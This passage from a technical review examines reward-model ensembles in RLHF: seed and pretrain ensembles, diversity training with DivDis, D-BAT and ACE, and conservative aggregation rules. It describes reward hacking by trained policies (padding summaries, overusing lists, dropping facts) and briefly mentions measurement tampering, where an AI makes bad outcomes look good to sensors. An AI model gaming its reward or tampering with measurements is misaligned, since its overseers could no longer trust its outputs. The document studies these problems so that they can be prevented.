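The pretrain ensemble did best in every row, but a larger single model was often as good a use of parameters. Five summary models of 770 million parameters, each from a different pretraining run, reached 85.0%, while one model of 3 billion reached 85.3% with fewer parameters in total. A single model of the next size also beat the pretrain ensemble in two of the three other comparisons of this kind in the table. The exception was dialogue, where the ensemble of 770-million-parameter models did better. Developers who can use a larger reward model should probably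 try that first, and build an ensemble once they can't go any larger.

The evaluator was trained on the same comparisons as the members, so it may share some of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a large language model not trained on these comparisons, to judge the responses selected by the largest reward models. Both kinds of ensemble again beat single models. The pretrain ensemble clearly beat the finetune ensemble on summaries, but the difference on dialogue was not statistically significant.

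Reinforcement learning optimizes much harder against the reward model, and the choice of members then mattered most when the reward models were small. When Eisenstein and colleagues halved the KL coefficient from 0.05 to 0.025 in the dialogue task with the smallest models, the evaluator's average score fell from 1.03 to −0.35 for policies trained on a single model and from 1.50 to 0.04 for the finetune ensemble, but only from 1.75 to 1.22 for the pretrain ensemble. With the largest models and the weakest KL penalty, the three scores were 2.25, 2.56 and 2.65. PaLM 2 detected more reward hacking in these policies than the T5 evaluator did, which suggests that the T5 evaluator had learned some of the same faults as the reward models.

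### Hacks that the whole ensemble rewarded

Eisenstein and colleagues then trained policies on a pretrain ensemble of the 770-million-parameter models, and on its members separately. They found five changes in the outputs that no ensemble had prevented.

In dialogue, lists came to make up about half of the answers when any of three of the five members was used alone as the reward model. The same happened with the ensemble of all five, so averaging in the other two gave no visible protection. In the Reddit task, the summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage copied from the post, although the preferred summaries in the training data had copied only slightly more than the rejected ones.

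The policy trained for factual consistency moved in the opposite direction. Its summaries quickly became shorter and dropped most of their numbers, and all five members gave them higher scores for this. These scores were arguably correct, because a summary that states fewer facts has fewer chances to contradict the article. The problem was rewarding consistency alone, and new members trained for the same objective will not fix it. On this task the ensembles improved little on single models, and using members from different pretraining runs made little difference.

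Eisenstein and colleagues explain the other hacks differently, citing earlier findings that ensembles estimate their uncertainty well near the boundary between two classes but underestimate it far from the training data. Once policy training has moved the responses that far from that data, all the members may extrapolate the same trend.

The summary example shows why disagreement is such a weak warning sign. Suppose five members have learned bonuses of 0.018, 0.019, 0.020, 0.021 and 0.022 per word. For a summary 36 words longer than usual, they add 0.72 points on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.05. Subtracting one standard deviation from the reward would still leave 93% of the bonus. Both the bonus and the disagreement grow in proportion to the extra length, so padding a summary further always raises the reward, even after the subtraction.

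The lists are harder to explain because they were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers. They may accompany something raters did reward, such as covering several points, or the models from all five pretraining runs may have learned a similar association from the same kind of web text.

Hidayat's (2026) bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, suggests that members also fail together when a spurious feature is very easy to learn. Hidayat placed handwritten digits on photographs and gave each digit its own set of N backgrounds, so the background alone identified the digit in training. The test reassigned the backgrounds to other digits. For small networks trained from scratch, this shortcut became harder to learn as N grew, because they had to learn N backgrounds per digit.

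With four backgrounds per digit, a single network classified 37.5% of the test images correctly and an ensemble of eight classified 42.1% correctly. With eight backgrounds, the ensemble raised accuracy from 71.3% to 88.4% and reduced the share of predictions that followed the background from 26.9% to 16.3%. With 32 or more, single networks already exceeded 91%, so an ensemble could add little. Ensembles therefore helped most when some training runs relied on the shortcut more than others. Response length is probably closer to the case with few backgrounds, where the shortcut is easy to learn, because a network can detect length without learning anything about the content.

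Two of Hidayat's other results weaken the case for seed ensembles. The large gain came from networks trained with squared error. With cross-entropy, which is closer to the loss used for reward models, the largest gain was 5.3 points. With 16 backgrounds, one larger network beat an ensemble of two smaller ones by 25 points at about the same total number of parameters, though the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 7 to 43 points.

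### Larger models and different families

The main comparison by Eisenstein et al. used reward models of at most 3 billion parameters, and later work has not repeated it with much larger ones. Zhang et al. and Zhai et al. used models of up to 7 billion parameters, but started all their members from one pretrained model. Other tests of seed ensembles, such as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), also used small reward models.

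Recent comparisons are often even smaller. In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) trained one reward model with several internal expert networks, then merged the experts into a single network that needs no more compute for scoring than an ordinary reward model. With a base model of 1.1 billion parameters, the merged model predicted 57.6% of human choices in one helpfulness dataset, compared with 55.0% for the average of four models with different seeds. The single ordinary reward model scored 44.6%, which is worse than guessing, so this setting provides little evidence about well-trained reward models.

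Pretraining a large model again just to improve an ensemble is usually too expensive. Using models that different companies have already pretrained is much cheaper, and these models differ in training text, architecture and fine-tuning as well as in seed. Their scores are then on different scales, so the developer has to convert them to a common scale before combining them.

Ensemble members built on different pretrained models differ in ways that the preference data don't remove. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on Llama or Gemma. They had each model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever. Models built on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about achievement and freedom, and those built on Gemma to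 words about love and relationships. In one pair that the same developer trained on the same comparisons, the Llama model ranked "Freedom" highest and the Gemma model ranked "Love" highest.

Christian and colleagues traced these preferences to the pretrained language models. The difference persisted when they trained their own reward models from both families on identical data. They also compared the underlying language models in 21 pairings, with Llama models of up to 70 billion parameters and Gemma models of up to 27 billion. The gap between "Freedom" and "Love" generally widened with size, which is some evidence that families do not simply converge as they grow. However, one-word answers are very different from full responses, and both families favored words about relationships, which filled five of the top ten places for Gemma and nearly four for Llama.

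Stylistic preferences may also be errors that ensemble members don't share. Fein and colleagues found that reward models favour or penalise the writing style of particular language models. The effect explained about 1% of the variation in reward rankings on average, but 4% to 16% for individual language models. Members built on different model families may favour different styles, and averaging would then weaken each preference. Averaging would do much less to reduce the tendency to agree with the user's mistakes, which all five reward models in that work shared.

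Large models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Under the effective-size formula, three models with that correlation are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Some of the correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction.

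Different models can make the same mistakes even on questions with a known answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote missed correct answers that some models had given. The vote gave weaker models the same weight as the best one.

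Neither of these experiments used reward models. Afrin and Shihab provide more direct evidence from five automated judges, including reward models, drawn from three families. On school mathematics problems with 32 candidate answers, averaging all five judges raised the share of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points over a single judge (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). The policy was weak, with only 3% of its answers correct. They could not tell from their data whether mixing families helped, because every two-member ensemble in their audit of different families came from a single family.

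*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy against a mixed group of four language models, from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The models judged whether each solution to a school mathematics problem was correct, and the policy's reward was the average log-probability they gave to "Yes". The reward rose more smoothly than with one judge, and accuracy improved at first, but with further training accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. One judge was the policy itself, so its judgements could change as it learned. The other three were frozen and came from different companies, but including them did not prevent the decline.

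## Training members to disagree on unlabelled cases

Different seeds and pretraining runs can lead ensemble members to rely on different features, but nothing in their training requires it. Several methods from image classification train each member to fit the labelled data and add a loss term that penalises members for making the same predictions on unlabelled data, where features that coincided in the labelled data no longer do.

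Suppose again that accuracy and length are completely correlated in the labelled pairs, and add unlabelled pairs in which one summary is short and accurate and the other is long and inaccurate. Two members that both score length would agree on the new pairs and be penalised, so training favours an ensemble in which one member scores length and the other scores accuracy. This step needs no labels for the new pairs, but a few labels can later show which member to keep.

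The mix rate is the share of unlabelled cases on which the competing features predict different labels. If the longer summary is the less accurate one in 300 of 1,000 unlabelled pairs, the mix rate is 0.3. The methods differ mainly in the mix rate they assume.

Lee and colleagues tested the idea on Waterbirds, a set of photographs of landbirds and waterbirds on land and water backgrounds. They removed every training photograph with a mismatched background, so that the background perfectly predicted the type of bird, and measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background. An ordinary ensemble of two members reached 34.8%. Using extra labels to pick the better of two ordinary members raised this only to 36.0%, because both relied on the background. When the two members were trained to disagree, picking the better one in the same way gave 82.4%.

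The method also worked on text. In one task, a model had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, words such as "never" signalled a contradiction. Worst-group accuracy rose from 22.8% with ordinary training to 71.5%.

### What each loss assumes

DivDis, the method that Lee and colleagues used, trains several output heads on one network and pushes their predictions towards statistical independence. The penalty is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled data:

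Σ P(a, b) · log[P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))]

Here P(a, b) is the share of cases that the first head labels a and the second labels b, and the sum runs over all combinations of labels. If both heads use each of two labels half the time, the penalty is 0 when they agree on half the cases and 0.69 when they always agree or never agree. The penalty is deliberately high when they never agree, because a head that reverses every prediction of another head still relies on the same features.

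A head that gives every unlabelled case the same label has zero mutual information with any other head. DivDis therefore has an optional term that keeps the proportion of each label that a head predicts close to an expected value, such as the proportion in the labelled data.

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, proposed D-BAT, which trains complete models one after another. Model A trains in the ordinary way. Model B then fits the same labels, with this penalty on each unlabelled case:

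−log[pA(0) · pB(1) + pA(1) · pB(0)]

The term in brackets is the probability that labels drawn independently from the two models' predictions would differ. If both models give 0.9 to the same label, that probability is 0.18 and the penalty is 1.7. If they give 0.9 to opposite labels, the probability is 0.82 and the penalty is 0.2.

D-BAT's justification is a worst-case argument. If some model fits both the labelled data and the new data, then model A's error on the new data cannot exceed its largest disagreement there with any model that fits the labels. Among the models that fit the labels, D-BAT looks for the one that disagrees most with A on the new data, so that the ensemble covers this worst case.

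Pagliardini and colleagues prove that this works in a simple case where colour and shape both match the label in every training example, model A relies on colour, and the two features conflict in every unlabelled case. To disagree with A, model B must predict the opposite of what colour indicates, which is what shape indicates. Shape also fits the labelled data, so B learns shape. The proof holds only at a mix rate of 1. If colour and shape agree on some unlabelled cases, the penalty still pushes the models to disagree there, and when they do, one of them must be wrong.

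*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) restricts the penalty to cases on which the members are already most likely to differ. The developer sets a lower bound on the mix rate, and ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation) trains the members to disagree confidently on that share of the cases. Here is one training step with members A and B, 1,000 unlabelled cases and a bound of 0.1.

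1. Each member gives every case a probability for label 0 and for label 1.
2. For each case, ACE computes pA(0) · pB(1) and pA(1) · pB(0), the probabilities of the two directions of disagreement.
3. The bound calls for 1,000 × 0.1 = 100 cases. ACE takes the 50 with the highest value of pA(0) · pB(1) and the 50 with the highest value of pA(1) · pB(0).
4. On the first 50, it trains A towards label 0 and B towards label 1. On the other 50, it does the reverse. The remaining 900 cases add nothing to the penalty.
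5. After the update, ACE selects cases again using the new predictions.

Suppose A gives label 1 a probability of 0.3 on some case and B gives it 0.6. Then pA(0) · pB(1) is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, which makes the case a good candidate for selection. If ACE selects it, the loss is −ln 0.7 − ln 0.6 = 0.87, which falls to 0.21 once A's probability for label 1 reaches 0.1 and B's reaches 0.9. If both members instead start at 0.9, the product is only 0.09, whichever member is assigned label 1. ACE therefore turns small initial differences between the members into large ones, but mostly does not change cases where they confidently agree.

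In their experiments, Daniels and colleagues selected cases within small training batches and usually raised the bound gradually from zero. When one direction of disagreement is much rarer than the other, a variant selects the 100 most likely disagreements regardless of direction.

Daniels and colleagues also prove, for two members, when members that have learned the two true features reach the lowest possible penalty.

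| Method | The penalty is lowest when | Mix rate at which the correct members reach that minimum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DivDis | The members' predictions are independent | 0.5, if each feature divides the cases evenly |
| D-BAT | The members differ on every case | 1 |
| ACE | The members differ confidently on the selected cases | Any rate at or above the assumed bound, in each direction |

Even if the correct pair of members has the lowest possible loss, training may not find it, because other pairs may have the same loss. Ordinary training, for example, gives the lowest possible loss to both the correct pair and two copies of the length-scoring member.

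### Results at different mix rates

Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on six datasets with complete correlations, varying the mix rate from 0.1 to 1. They measured how accurately the two members recovered the two features, using test labels to match members to features. DivDis did best at a mix rate of 0.5 and D-BAT at 1.0, as the theory predicts, and both became less accurate as the mix rate moved away from those values.

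ACE with a bound of 0.5 beat the other methods at mix rates of 0.5 and above, but did poorly at lower rates. With a bound of 0.1, it was the best method at a mix rate of 0.1 but lost accuracy as the rate rose, probably because the penalty with this cautious bound leaves out most of the cases that could separate the features.

They also used the original Waterbirds data, in which about 95% of training photographs have a matching background, so the correlation is incomplete. The table gives the accuracies with their spreads.

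| Method | Worst-group accuracy on birds | Accuracy on backgrounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ACE, bound 0.5 | 70.9 ± 2.3 | 90.7 ± 1.1 |
| DivDis | 67.7 ± 8.1 | 72.9 ± 1.3 |
| ACE, bound 0.1 | 53.9 ± 12.8 | 74.0 ± 3.6 |
| Ordinary training | 51.1 ± 10.2 | 63.1 ± 2.9 |
| D-BAT | 33.1 ± 23.4 | 68.7 ± 1.5 |

The 3.2-point gap between ACE and DivDis on birds is well within DivDis's spread, so it doesn't show that ACE is better at the intended task. ACE did separate the background much more cleanly. Half of the test photographs have a mismatched background, which suits both DivDis and ACE with a bound of 0.5. A bound of 0.1 is also valid for these data, but ACE with that bound barely improved on ordinary training.

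D-BAT's result probably understates how well the method can perform. Daniels and colleagues gave its penalty a weight of 0.15 on Waterbirds, while Pagliardini and colleagues had found that 0.0001 worked best. With that weight, they reported higher average accuracy than ordinary training (88.7% against 86.0%). However, Pagliardini and colleagues chose the weight using labelled data from the target distribution, which Daniels and colleagues deliberately avoided. DivDis also did better when its developers tested it, with a worst-group accuracy of 81.0% after tuning on average target accuracy.

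D-BAT also depends on the first model relying almost exclusively on one feature. If that model uses both bird and background, disagreeing with it does not isolate either. When Daniels and colleagues supplied separate labels for the background, D-BAT's average accuracy on birds rose from 60.2% to 89.6%. A reward model trained on noisy comparisons is likely to mix many features, so D-BAT looks like the least suitable of the three methods for preference data.

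When the correlation is incomplete, a developer may not need an ensemble. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, perturbed the inputs to a fully trained model and found that its predictions flipped far more often on training examples that broke the correlation. Giving those examples more influence in a new round of training raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, without group labels. The training set-ups differ, so this figure is not directly comparable with those in the table. The method needs labelled examples that break the correlation, and training for disagreement has its clearest advantage when there are none.

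### Which unlabelled data to use

A developer without labels usually doesn't know the mix rate, so needing a suitable one is a serious practical problem. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, studied DivDis and D-BAT on points in a square, where the true label depends on horizontal position and the spurious feature on vertical position. The first classifier used vertical position. At a mix rate of 1, D-BAT's second classifier found the true boundary, while DivDis's learned a diagonal boundary that depended on both features. At 0.5, DivDis's found the true boundary, while D-BAT's reversed the first classifier's predictions.

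The same pattern appeared in images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points as the mix rate moved away from each method's best value. Neither adding members nor changing the penalty's weight restored the lost accuracy.

The unlabelled data need not match the final task exactly. Pagliardini and colleagues trained tumour classifiers on tissue images from some hospitals and tested them on images from another. Ordinary training reached 80.3% accuracy, while D-BAT reached 93.1% with unlabelled images from the test hospital and 88.8% with unlabelled images from a different one. On the digit-and-vehicle images, where ordinary training was at chance, D-BAT reached 73.3% with unlabelled images of cars and trucks but only 58.0% with unlabelled images of animals and other objects.

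ACE offers a partial answer, since its bound only has to be no higher than the true mix rate. Daniels and colleagues suggest training with a range of bounds and keeping the highest one that does not noticeably worsen the loss on held-out data. Once the bound exceeds the true mix rate, ACE must force disagreement on cases where the features agree, so the loss should rise. The change in loss was a strong signal on artificial images and a moderate one on more realistic images. However, this method takes many training runs, and Daniels and colleagues chose their threshold for a noticeable rise knowing the true mix rates.

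Benoit and colleagues propose combining several penalties according to an estimate of the mix rate, or collecting unlabelled data with a chosen mix rate. A developer could also generate the data. Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, trained an image generator on data whose features were fully correlated. Partway through training, the generator produced combinations of features missing from those data. Ensembles trained to disagree on 3,000 generated images were almost always within 5% of the diversity they reached with real images. Developers of reward models can already use the policy to generate as many new responses as they want.

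### Disagreement over irrelevant features

Members can satisfy the penalty without learning the intended feature. Pagliardini and colleagues point out that it may be easier for a network to tell unlabelled data from labelled data than to find another way to predict the labels. Model B can then copy A on anything that resembles the labelled data and reverse A's predictions on everything else. Larger networks do this more easily, which is one reason the best weight for D-BAT's penalty ranged from 1 down to 0.000001 across experiments.

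Benoit and colleagues prove more generally that, for 1,000 unlabelled cases with two possible labels, there is a set of 1,999 classifiers in which any two agree on at most half the cases and none is right more than half the time. Diversity alone therefore does not guarantee that any member does better than chance, even with more members than any developer would train.

However, networks do not learn arbitrary labellings. They learn some patterns more readily than others, and the methods work when the intended feature is among the patterns learned readily. The choice of network therefore matters a great deal. On two image datasets, switching from the best pretrained network to the next best lowered performance by 10 to 20 points. In another experiment, Benoit and colleagues kept the labelled data fixed and changed the unlabelled data. With one unlabelled set, a simple network reached 89.2%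 under D-BAT and a convolutional network reached 56.7%. With the other, the simple network reached 55.4% and the convolutional network 77.0%.

Adding members did not close such gaps. On Waterbirds with a complete correlation, DivDis with its next-best network had a worst-group accuracy of 49.4% with two members and 48.4% with five. But more heads can help when the data contain more competing features. Lee and colleagues combined four images, each of which predicted the label, into one. Increasing the number of heads from two to four raised the best accuracy on the house-number image from 66.5% to 75.1%.

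Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that members may disagree over unrelated features. They suggest penalising differences between the network's internal representations of labelled and unlabelled data, so that the network cannot easily distinguish the two. Benoit and colleagues suggest giving members different architectures and pretraining, which would combine this approach with the mixed-family ensembles discussed earlier.

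### The cost in accuracy

If one member is already right on a case, training another to disagree with it makes the other wrong. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023) compared nearly 600 ensembles of image classifiers and found that trading members' accuracy for diversity could help ensembles of small networks but harmed ensembles of large ones. Even discouraging diversity often did no harm in large networks. Using higher-capacity models brought far larger gains than mixing architectures or training procedures. Similarly, in experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, larger reward models often matched ensembles of smaller ones.

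Penalties on unlabelled data can also lower accuracy on labelled data, although they are meant to avoid this trade-off by still requiring members to fit the labels. Scimeca and colleagues trained ensembles of 100 image classifiers on data in which several features predicted the label equally well. Without a penalty, every member relied on the same shortcut. The table shows what happened when they added the DivDis penalty, applied to real images without that correlation. Accuracy is the members' average on data like the training data.

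| Images | Shortcut | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty | Members still using the shortcut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coloured shapes | Colour | 100% | 81.8% | 86% |
| UTKFace portraits | Ethnicity | 92.0% | 85.9% | 94% |
| CelebA portraits | Pale skin | 85.7% | 84.3% | 100% |

Most members kept the shortcut, and average accuracy fell. Other penalties moved more members away from the shortcut but reduced accuracy by a similar or greater amount. On the CelebA portraits, the most successful penalty moved 14% of the members away from it and cut accuracy to 72.4%.

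These averages matter less if the developer later picks one good member. Scimeca and colleagues also found that the ensembles' accuracy on the neglected features rose in every experiment, by about 0.5% to 8%. But if 86 of 100 equally weighted members still follow the shortcut, it will dominate the ensemble's average.

### Carrying the recipe over to preference pairs

No published study appears to have trained reward models to disagree on unlabelled response pairs. The closest test with language models is an experiment by Daniels and colleagues on measurement tampering. This happens when an AI system makes a bad outcome look good to the sensors that check it. A classifier learns from trusted cases, where good measurements always mean good outcomes, and must then recognise faked measurements. On one dataset, ACE came within one percentage point of the best specialised method on a standard measure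 of detection. On the other, it clearly beat the simple baselines but not the best specialised method. A response that looks good to a rater without being good poses a similar problem, but the labels in these tests were much cleaner than human preferences.

Reward-model researchers have kept ensemble members different in other ways. Zhai and colleagues diversified the adapters themselves, not their predictions on new pairs. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) trains its heads on labelled pairs and keeps each one close to its own reference weights, so that the heads don't collapse into a single solution. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) fits eight reward models to the split in annotators' votes on each pair. Its members' preferences differ, but these differences represent disagreement among people rather than competing explanations of the same labels.

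An adaptation of ACE to reward models could proceed as follows.

1. Train two or more members briefly on the labelled comparisons. They could start as separate heads on one network, like the ten that *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained on a frozen 2-billion-parameter model, although adapters or separate models leave more room for different features.
2. For each of many prompts, sample two responses from the current policy and put them in random order. Nobody labels these pairs.
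3. Use the Bradley-Terry formula to turn each member's two scores into a probability that it prefers the second response.
4. Apply the ACE step. With 1,000 pairs and a bound of 0.1, select 50 pairs on which A is likely to prefer the first response and B the second, and 50 for the reverse. Train the members towards those preferences while they continue to fit the labelled comparisons.
5. Draw new pairs as the policy changes, and repeat.

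The random order makes the two directions of disagreement about equally common, so ACE's even split is reasonable. It also makes each feature favour the second response about half the time, so the best mix rate for DivDis is 0.5.

Noisy preferences make the selection in step 4 harder than it is with images. Suppose two members have length bonuses of 0.018 and 0.022 per word. If one summary is 36 words longer than another and otherwise equal, the members prefer the longer one with probabilities of 0.66 and 0.69, and the more likely of the two ways they can disagree has a probability of 0.24. If the summaries are nearly identical, both members give 0.5, and each way of disagreeing has a probability of 0.25. ACE would therefore select the nearly identical pair first, and the members might learn to disagree about something trivial. A developer could leave out pairs that every member scores almost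 equally, but this is also untested.

The labels also restrain the members less. Suppose A and B have both learned a bonus of 0.02 per word, and ACE selects pairs whose summaries differ by 36 words. The members can reach 90% confidence in opposite directions by changing their bonuses to about +0.061 and −0.061. This lowers the loss on each selected pair by 1.3 nats. With summary lengths distributed as in the earlier example, it raises the average loss per labelled comparison by less than 0.1 nats, counting both members. Unless the penalty has a small weight, training will favour this solution, though neither member has learned anything new about accuracy. The average of the two members would ignore length, which is right only if readers don't value the extra detail.

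Drawing unlabelled pairs from the current policy trains the members to disagree about responses they will actually have to score. But the mix rate changes as the policy changes. For example, once the policy writes nearly every answer as a list, almost no pair contrasts a list with plain prose, and the penalty can no longer separate list format from quality. A developer would therefore do better to start before the policy has drifted far and to keep some responses from the starting policy among the unlabelled pairs.

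## Combining the members' scores into one reward

Best-of-n and reinforcement learning both require a single number for each response, so a developer with five trained members must combine their scores. The obvious choices are the average and, for more caution, the lowest score, but only the average works on raw scores.

### Putting the members on a common scale

The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't change when a constant is added to all of a member's scores for a prompt, so each member can have a different constant. Suppose three members rank the responses to a prompt sensibly, but their constants are +5, 0 and −5. If the scores otherwise differ by only a point or two, the minimum is always the third member's score and the median is always the second's, so either method uses only one of the three trained models.

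A penalty for disagreement also goes wrong, because an error can raise or lower it depending on which member makes the error. If only the first member overrates a response by one point, the variance among the three scores rises from 16.7 to 20.2, which increases the penalty. If only the third member does so, its score moves closer to the others and the variance falls to 13.6, which reduces the penalty.

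The average doesn't have this problem, because the constants shift it equally for every response to a prompt.

Eisenstein and colleagues fix the constants during training by adding a second term to the loss for each pair:

−log sigmoid(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)) + η · (r(x, preferred) + r(x, rejected))²

They set η to 0.01. If one member scores a pair of responses 7 and 6 and another scores them 0.5 and −0.5, both give the preferred response a 73% chance of winning, so the first term is the same for both. The second term is 1.69 for the first member and 0 for the other. Training therefore pulls each pair's scores towards a sum of zero, and a score of zero comes to mean a typical response to that prompt. η has to stay small because, when a prompt has three or more responses, every pair can sum to zero only if all the scores are zero.

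Anyone copying the formula from the paper should check the sign. Eisenstein and colleagues print the new term with a plus in an objective that they maximise, which would push the sums away from zero. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty estimates for reward models from ETH Zurich, puts the same term in a loss to minimise, as above. It calls the step crucial and often overlooked, since stray constants otherwise inflate the measured disagreement.

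Reward models that are already trained, such as those from different companies, can be corrected simply by scoring several of the starting policy's responses to each prompt and subtracting each member's average for that prompt from its scores. Models that learn from labels on single responses, like the factual consistency models described earlier, have no free constant to remove. The developer should also compare how widely the members' scores spread. Bradley-Terry training fixes the unit in principle, since a lead of 1 always means a 73% predicted chance of being preferred, but a member trained for longer or on cleaner labels will often give larger leads and dominate the ensemble's average.

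### Four rules and four responses

Once the scores are comparable, the mean and the median need no further explanation. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, by Coste, Anwar and colleagues, compares the mean with two more cautious rules. One takes the minimum, so that a response scores well only if every member rates it highly. The other subtracts a multiple w of the variance among the J members' scores:

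mean − w · (1/J) · Σ (r_j − mean)²

Both are forms of conservative aggregation, in which disagreement among members lowers the reward. Eisenstein and colleagues test a similar method that subtracts the standard deviation of the members' scores.

Comparing an honest response with three flawed ones shows how the rules differ. All five members score the honest response at 1.0. Only one member rewards the flaw in the first flawed response (0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 5.0), three reward the flaw in the second (2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 0.1 and 0.2), and all five reward the flaw in the third (2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.2 and 1.8).

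| Rule | Honest response | One member fooled | Three members fooled | All members fooled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | 1.00 | 1.16 | 1.26 | 2.00 |
| Median | 1.00 | 0.20 | 1.90 | 2.00 |
| Minimum | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.80 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.85 | 1.99 |

The mean scores all three flawed responses above the honest one. The median ignores a single extreme score, but it still rewards a flaw that three of five members share, as happened with lists in the dialogue experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues. The minimum works as long as one member doesn't reward the flaw. When every member rewards it, all four rules score the flawed response much higher, since the members hardly disagree.

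The variance penalty grows with the square of the gap between scores, so it is light for small disagreements and heavy for large ones. In the earlier example with five length bonuses between 0.018 and 0.022 per word, padding always raised the reward when the standard deviation was subtracted. Subtracting half the variance stops this, but only after 10,000 extra words.

Conservative rules such as the minimum can also reject good responses. If four members score an unusual but excellent response at 1.5 and the fifth misjudges it at −1.0, the minimum is −1.0 and the response loses to the honest one. Even without such outliers, the minimum is noisier than the mean or median. When the members' private errors are independent and normally distributed with a variance of 1, the mean of five scores has an error variance of 0.20, the median 0.29 and the minimum 0.45. So the mean should do best unless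 a few private errors are very large and the search is extensive enough to find them, in which case the conservative rules should do better.

### Large gains with labels from a model

Coste and colleagues tested the rules in a set-up like Gao and colleagues'. The evaluator was AlpacaFarm's public 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on human preferences. A 1.4-billion-parameter policy wrote two responses to each of 46,000 instructions, and the evaluator chose the better one. Because human raters often disagree, Coste and colleagues also made a second version of the data with 25% of the labels swapped at random. They trained finetune ensembles of five members with 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters each.

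The best-of-n experiments used up to 12,500 responses per prompt, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8.4 nats. With 44-million-parameter members and clean labels, all three combination rules (the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty) raised the evaluator's final score about 30% above that of the average single model. With noisy labels, the gain was about 75%. Among the three rules, the evaluator's score started to fall as n grew only under the mean, and only with noisy labels.

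The percentages make the gains look bigger than they are, because a reward score has no natural zero to measure a percentage from. Win rates are easier to interpret. The table shows how often the ensemble's response beat a single model's response, according to the evaluator, when 25% of the labels were wrong.

| Optimisation | Size of each member | Mean | Minimum | Variance penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
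| Best-of-12,500 | 7 million | 57.7% | 58.8% | 61.3% |
| Best-of-12,500 | 44 million | 57.8% | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| Best-of-12,500 | 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 71.2% | 73.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7 million | 50.8% | 57.9% | 59.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 44 million | 60.2% | 62.2% | 63.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.3 billion | 56.2% | 62.9% | 63.1% |

The 75% gain in score corresponds to a win rate of about 58%. In best-of-n, the choice of rule made little difference, and most of the benefit came from using an ensemble. In reinforcement learning, the conservative rules beat the mean by 2 to 8 points. Win rates there varied by about 3 points depending on which single model was the opponent, so the gap at 44 million parameters may be due to chance, but the conservative rules did better at all three sizes.

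No combining rule fully prevented overoptimisation in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. With the minimum or the variance penalty, a KL coefficient of 0.01 was enough to prevent it and barely reduced quality. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, and the policy ended up noticeably worse. With noisy labels, the mean gave its best result at 0.1.

With noisy labels, the variance among the members' scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on their mean score, but only by about 20% when it trained with a variance penalty of weight 0.1. We would expect this if the policy trained on the mean was finding responses that one member overrated. The exact weight of the penalty mattered little. Adding a fourth member visibly improved results, but a fifth added little.

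In one example from the paper, the prompt asked for the closest airport to Seattle. The policy trained on a single reward model wrote a long paragraph that kept repeating that the airport was a major hub. The policies trained with the minimum and the variance penalty repeated themselves far less, but they said the airport was about 43 and 70 miles away, respectively. The correct distance from the city centre is about 14 miles, so the repetitive answer of 10 was closer. One prompt is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the ensembles having removed a quirk of individual members and left a weakness that no member could detect.

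### Why Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic

Coste and colleagues concluded that conservative rules practically eliminate overoptimisation in best-of-n, and in reinforcement learning when combined with a small KL penalty. Two months later, Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. I think most of this difference comes from the source of the labels.

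In the first study, the model that wrote the labels also judged the results, so biases in the labels can't show up as errors. If that model gives a bonus of 0.02 per word, a member that learns the bonus is counted as correct, and a policy that pads its answers appears to improve. The errors that can show up come from the members' small size, their seeds and the swapped labels, and many of these aren't shared between members. Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons for dialogue and Reddit summaries. Raters in those comparisons may consistently favour some features, and every member can then learn the same bias.

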